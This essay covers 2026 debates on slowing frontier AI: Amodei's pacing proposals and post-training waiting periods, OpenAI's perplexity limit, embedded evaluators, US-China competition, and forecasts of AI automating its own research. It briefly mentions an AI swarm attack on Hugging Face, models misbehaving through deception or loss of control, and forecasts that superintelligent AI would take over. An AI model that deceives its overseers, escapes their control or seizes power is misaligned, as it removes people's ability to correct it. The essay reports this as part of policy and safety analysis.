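The postponed pretraining run is harder to explain that way. Dario Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted the delay. Anthropic was level with OpenAI on Epoch's index at the time, so it also held back without a significant lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even so, the premise would be seriously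 weakened only if Anthropic fell clearly behind in January and still waited.

### The call to pace the frontier

In June, before the summer's incidents became public, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow down or briefly halt work on frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covers an essay from the same month, in which Amodei wanted the government to be able to keep dangerous models off the market. Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI called for worldwide limits on development instead, because a dangerous system could do harm before anyone released it. The summer's incidents supported that concern, since they happened during testing.

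By September, some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. Employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two Anthropic researchers resigned, and one of them, Jacob Coxon, said that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might slow down together with its rivals, though the rivals might not agree to it.

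The following day, 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

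He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about deception or loss of control from the weak models of that time. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the risk. The delays so far, such as the one of six weeks, are short by that standard.

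Amodei proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

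Anthropic committed only to the first, which does not directly slow anything down. The next month, it told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz notes. The postponed training run suggests that the company's plans have since changed.

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect people from misuse but do little about self-improvement, because a company's own researchers would still have them.

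Altman soon explained that the pacing he had agreed to meant accepting slower progress than would be possible, but not stopping, according to the Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable. This is more useful than a check before release because it happens before the model gains the new abilities. Outsiders can't tell how often a safety case has led OpenAI to postpone a run.

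### Objections from both sides

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown within days. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, quotes Trump's reason as "whoever wins AI wins". If Trump is right, a country that slows down alone risks everything, but Amodei had proposed agreements and chip export controls partly to avoid that risk.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that AI companies didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he cited a model Meta had held back. His example shows that a company can delay a release on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1. But Meta was well behind the leaders and had less to lose by waiting.

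Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had said in Paris more than a year earlier, in June 2025, that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that developers should work in the open if they want AI to be safe. Openness would help outsiders check a company's claims, but it would also spread methods for speeding up research, the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's report. Huang also has a clear interest in the outcome, because Nvidia earns more when AI companies train more models.

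On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that nobody can enforce it in court. None of the three measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, which helps explain why opponents of a slowdown could sign. On the same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. In October he appointed Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

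OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing more advanced models after calling for a slower pace, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had also supported Amodei's plan, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The companies' definition of pacing allows these releases, which makes it so loose that it is hard to say what would violate it.

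Critics on the other side think even a strict version would fall short. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

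Amodei holds that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, the dispute is about how to get other countries to join. Otherwise, it is about whether anyone knows how to build such systems safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he believes careful companies can.

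If Anthropic alone stopped, frontier AI development would hardly slow at first, since OpenAI and Google are level with it or only weeks behind. The case for SURA is therefore mostly that it would raise awareness. Governments might take notice if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business because it thought the work too dangerous, but they might also treat it as the loss of one competitor.

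### Fourteen days or ninety

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with a more specific proposal. He wants the law to make companies wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. That version exempts safety research, according to Freedom Bunker.

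Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to disaster, six waits of 14 days would postpone it by 84 days. He assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that research stops during each wait. In fact researchers can go on working with the previous model. If research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of W days costs the company only

delay = W × (1 − 1/k)

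If k is 1.5, a 14-day wait causes a delay of less than five days, and Häggström's six waits together cause a delay of 28 days. If a new generation would otherwise take four months, a 14-day wait makes it take about 4% longer, a 60-day wait 17% longer, and a 90-day wait 25% longer.

The wait would matter much more if self-improvement began to accelerate sharply. A company could not use a new model to build the next one until the wait ended, however quickly the model could do the work. If each model helps build its successor, a 90-day wait allows only about four generations a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. A fixed wait would therefore rule out growth that approaches infinity by a particular date. Amodei fairly compares his proposal to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which also matters most when the reaction is close to running away.

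A company could weaken the rule without breaking it. Anthropic's version applies only to a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so a series of small improvements might never trigger it. The exemption for safety research is also hard to police, because such research can make AI more commercially useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it later helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

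Anthropic chose 14 days because of competition. It supports a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days but won't wait that long alone, although by the estimate above the longer wait would delay each generation by only 20 to 30 days. This behaviour fits the fifth premise well.

### A limit that every company can measure

Another proposal, from OpenAI, would limit how capable models may become, whereas waiting periods control how a company uses them. In the article that published OpenAI's perplexity series, Jakub Pachocki suggests that developers agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity score until they can understand and monitor AI well enough, for example until they have a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI expects new "transformative capabilities" at a score of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Its scores have recently been falling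 by 0.156 a year. At that rate, developers would reach this range about five to six months after the model that scored 0.76, so they would have to agree on a limit soon for it to matter.

Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. On 30 November, OpenAI made the proposal part of a broader principle that people must decide how much smarter than themselves to let AI become.

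A common limit needs a common scale, and scores based on different tokenizers aren't comparable. Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's only because it uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use the same test text. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte instead, as Mowshowitz reports. If a text has B bytes and a tokenizer splits it into N tokens, then

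bits per byte = (N × log-perplexity) / (B × ln 2)

One company's tokenizer might split 400 bytes of code into 100 tokens, and its model might have a log-perplexity of 0.91. Another company's tokenizer might split the same code into 90 tokens, and its model might have a log-perplexity of 1.01. Both come to about 0.33 bits per byte, so the models predict the code equally well. An outside body would also have to keep the test text secret, because a company that had the text could train its model on it.

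More fundamentally, as Pachocki acknowledges, perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, so a limit set a little below GPT-4's score would still have allowed the far more capable GPT-5.2. Nobody knows the lowest possible score for a given text either, and near that minimum a tiny improvement could mean a big jump in ability. Pachocki therefore wants limits based on perplexity and other measurements.

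Governments could instead limit training compute, which is easier to check because large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. For that reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers perplexity to compute, though he isn't sure it is the right measure for pacing.

Anthropic has said it prefers tests of specific capabilities, but it hasn't named one to use. It also hasn't published its own perplexity scores. Securities law may be part of the reason, because Anthropic is in the quiet period after its share sale until 14 December, and anything it says about its business during that period can create legal trouble. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of open models would accept a limit at all. They would have the most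 reason to refuse if the limit stopped them just as they were catching up.

### Checking, and making it binding

Evaluators inside the companies could verify such an agreement. In some countries, government supervisors already have desks alongside the staff at banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a company had used a new model in the first 14 days after training, which nobody can tell from the finished product.

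Anthropic agreed in October to outside assessment by METR and says evaluators have begun work. OpenAI has also let some evaluators in. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because full access would expose trade secrets. He calls OpenAI's evaluators "somewhat embedded". The missing access matters most for self-improvement, since companies most want to keep secret the methods that speed up research.

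Even with good evidence, the companies might not be legally allowed to make a deal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination need the government's help, while Altman says companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. Both can be right, because a company may publish its safety standards and slow down by its own choice. An agreement that nobody will train a bigger model before a certain date would do the most good, but it also carries the greatest legal risk.

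A law would avoid this problem and the temptation to cheat. Amodei's second essay outlines one with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a power to control the pace of frontier development. He wants the law to set a minimum that states can add to, and he doesn't want it to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company that only wanted to satisfy the letter of the law.

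Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, says in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He also says that rules only rich companies can follow would keep newcomers out. The worry about officials is reasonable, particularly if an agency can lengthen the waiting period as it likes. The point about newcomers applies more to the paperwork than to the waiting period, which holds back the leading companies and gives the others time to catch up.

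### Rivals abroad

Some of the companies that would catch up are Chinese. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so a long pause by the United States alone could erase the whole lead. A waiting period would shrink it gradually. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait adds 30 days to a four-month generation, so American companies would lose about 73 days of progress a year. If Chinese companies kept to the old American pace, a lead of 6 to 12 months would last between two and a half and five years. A lead of about four months, which is Epoch's estimate of how far behind open models are, would last about 20 months.

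Amodei wants to protect the American lead by keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and by stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' answers, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He also wants China to cooperate on safety. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied that his plan was meant to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Protecting the lead makes cooperation harder, since a government has little reason to accept limits from a country trying to keep it behind.

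Verification would also be harder between countries. Satellites and records of chip sales can reveal a large data centre, but not whether researchers inside it are using a new model to build its successor. Neither China nor the United States is likely to welcome the other's evaluators into its companies. An international limit would therefore probably have to apply to chips or training compute, and would gradually become less meaningful as algorithms improve.

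After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government has agreed to slow down. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei praised the White House for setting up the channel and encouraging further cooperation.

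## Forecasts of when AI could build its own successor

How much a delay of six weeks or 90 days achieves depends partly on how soon AI could build its own successor. Forecasts made in 2026 give dates for advanced AI from 2027 to 2050, but the earliest and latest dates are for very different events. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and still doubt that it will outdo good professionals at every kind of office work before 2050.

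### Which event

The earliest milestone is usually the automated coder. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) test for it by asking whether a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of test to the superhuman AI researcher. A company that has one would rather rely on AI alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

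In May 2026, The Decoder reported the odds that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people. OpenAI's automated AI researcher would still work under human supervision, and OpenAI's date for it is a target, so it is both a plan and a forecast. On 28 September, more than 20 researchers published a paper on a narrower event, the automation of research projects that last months. The researchers include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

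General AI has no agreed definition. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about "weakly general AI" and a harder one about the "first general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a complicated model car. An AI wouldn't need that skill to build its successor. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asks about an AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

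Superintelligence is the most demanding milestone. The AI Futures Project's version is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews a member of OpenAI's board, speaking as a private citizen, about a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz notes that people who talk about "timelines" sometimes mean the time until humans can no longer change the outcome, which could come before or after any of these milestones.

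| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Probability or date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | None stated |
| AI Futures Project, all six authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
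| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | September 2026 | AI automates research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 | Some tentative extrapolations hold |
| Clark | May 2026 | Successor built without people | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
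| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | General AI, on the definition above | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | It arrives before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Presumably as above |
| Shlegeris | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | None stated |
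| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Greenblatt | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Much likelier than he had thought within one to two years | None stated |

Some of these forecasters disagree less than their headlines suggest. Shlegeris and Christiano both think superintelligence will probably not arrive within a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, could agree with that, though he presumably gives it less than a one-in-three chance. A one-in-three chance is still alarming if, as Shlegeris believes, AI would then probably take over.

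Clark has since moved his forecast to an earlier date. According to the blogger therandomarchivist, he said in October that full recursive self-improvement was more likely in 2027 than in 2028. One reason was TasteVal, a test of how well models judge which experiments are worth running. Performance on one measure, based on experiment compute, had recently doubled about every three months, a 16-fold increase per year. On a stricter measure, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget, it doubled every 14.6 months, a 1.8-fold increase per year. Research judgement could be the last part of the work that requires people, so a forecast based on the first measure would give a much earlier date.

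### Extending a time horizon by hand

The simplest way to make a forecast is to extend a measured trend. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours when it appeared in April 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

away. If the horizon doubles every three months, which is close to METR's fastest estimate, models get there in about 10 months, or February 2027. At seven months per doubling, the older estimate, it takes nearly 24 months, until about March 2028.

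These dates are for models that succeed half the time. At an 80% success rate, Claude Opus 4.5 could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as at 50%. If that ratio still holds, the length of task models can handle must double another 3.4 times before they finish month-long tasks 80% of the time, which puts the dates at December 2027 and March 2030. The starting point is only a lower bound. The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time, but AI's help with research could shorten it and a shortage of computing power could lengthen it.

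Knowing when AI could do month-long tasks wouldn't tell us when it could build its successor, because that also requires deciding what to research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the necessary 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

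A year of work is 12 working months, or another 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, getting from Mythos Preview to that level would take until about September 2029. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, so his forecast presumably assumes that later doublings come faster. Lifland and colleagues say people disagree strongly about how much to expect this speedup, and that the disagreement can lead to vastly different dates.

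### Other methods

Forecasters can also extrapolate from the share of research that AI leads. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. If the share keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will reach 100% around February 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, with the odds multiplying by the same factor every six months, it will pass 90% by February 2027. Two measurements can't show which curve is right. Even at 100%, a person would supervise every task, because "leads" is one level short of autonomous.

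In August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to forecast by extrapolating coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no benefit, so they subtracted 1, estimated how quickly the remainder doubles, and extended that trend to the level they expected of an automated coder. They tried the same with revenue.

The group's model simulates how progress changes as AI takes over more research. After METR's report on Anthropic, the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which is how it interpreted METR's estimate. It compared the result with several simpler extrapolations.

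| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per index point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels, extended | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff, extended | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because these methods depend heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. A late-November study by OpenAI found that its models' progress had sped up only slightly on a measure similar to METR's, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If Anthropic spent part of the past year catching up, its progress should slow once it has caught up.

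The earliest date is also the most sensitive to its assumptions. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance, so keeping only the simulated futures that reach it leaves the extreme ones. If Toby Ord is right that Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, and AI caused 80% of the gain, then AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.3. In that case, the group kept the wrong futures. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

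Surveys rely on expert judgement instead of a single trend, so they can allow for things that no trend captures, such as a new law. But they can go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May, months before METR's report, and has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Its 2050 median assumes that the panel will agree general AI exists before 2100, which the typical expert gives only an 80% chance. The date with an even chance overall is therefore later than 2050. It falls 62.5% of the way through the distribution, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

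### From an automated researcher to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as one more research problem, so it takes evidence that the first is near as evidence that the second is near too. Tadepalli objects that this assumption is what people with longer timelines dispute. They think AI would need data from fields outside AI research, which could take a long time to collect however good the AI researcher is. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds.

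Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates the two questions but draws more from the report. He regards it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate its own research, and as moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. The two views are partly compatible, because a strong feedback loop could make AI much better at coding, mathematics and designing experiments while it still lacked the data to run a hospital.

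### How earlier forecasts fared

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That was far too early, but recent forecasters have been wrong in both directions, sometimes within a year.

In the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025, AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. By the end of 2025, its authors thought this was too fast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected less help from AI before full automation. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the new date for superintelligence as 2034 and quoted Kokotajlo saying things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

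Such reports exaggerated the change because they compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, as Longterm Wiki explains in its summary of the group's correction. The median can be years later than the most likely year if a forecaster thinks AI could arrive soon but might take decades.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 on the AI Futures Project's blog. On the quantitative predictions, progress had been about two thirds as fast as in the scenario. Nine months later, the group concluded from METR's report that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The group had lengthened its forecasts largely because it wrongly expected this contribution to be smaller. Lifland then moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

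Greenblatt's record is similar. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he noted that progress had fallen short of the very fast case he had considered plausible. In that case, models would have had an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, several models in a row then beat his expectations, starting with Claude Opus 4.5.

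In spring 2026, he estimated that AI had raised labour productivity at Anthropic 1.6-fold, according to Todd, while the staff's estimate was fourfold. He wrote for Redwood Research that if he believed the staff's figure, his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong about how much progress would speed up in 2026.

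Another forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the growth of time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing. Its headline rate was tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The rate reported for GPT-6 Astra in November was the same, so the slowdown had not yet begun.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate benchmark scores in 2026 and overestimate what AI can do in real work, where Naam found much slower growth than *AI 2027* implied. Both errors matter because building a successor takes coding that a program can check and messy decisions that it can't.

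Mowshowitz also criticises the recent revisions, but for being late. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the speed-up for months, and he thinks forecasters should have moved their dates then instead of waiting for METR. But that would have meant trusting the companies' own accounts, and there were good reasons not to.

### Whether forecasters have an interest in the answer

The companies have the clearest interest in these forecasts, because an early date can attract investors and staff, though it can also lead governments to regulate. Missing its target would do OpenAI little harm, because the company has published no test for success.

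The nonprofits that warn about AI don't sell it, but they have an interest too. The AI Futures Project's November post gives dates and calls for a pause, and an early date makes a pause look more urgent. Mother Jones describes these groups as a small world, in which Ajeya Cotra, who extrapolated METR's findings to superintelligence within a year, is married to Christiano. People who know each other well can persuade one another without new evidence, so their forecasts count for less than the same number of independent ones.

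METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that one co-author of the Anthropic report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires recusal in such cases. But because of Anthropic's redactions, a forecaster who relies on the report also has to trust METR's judgement.

The forecasters' interests don't explain their forecasts very well. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates, even though that weakened its case for urgency. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, yet he wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms, which would hurt OpenAI's business.

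Outsiders may also find it hard to tell which forecasters were right. The AI Futures Project defines its coder and researcher by what a company would rather give up, and companies are unlikely to make that choice in public.
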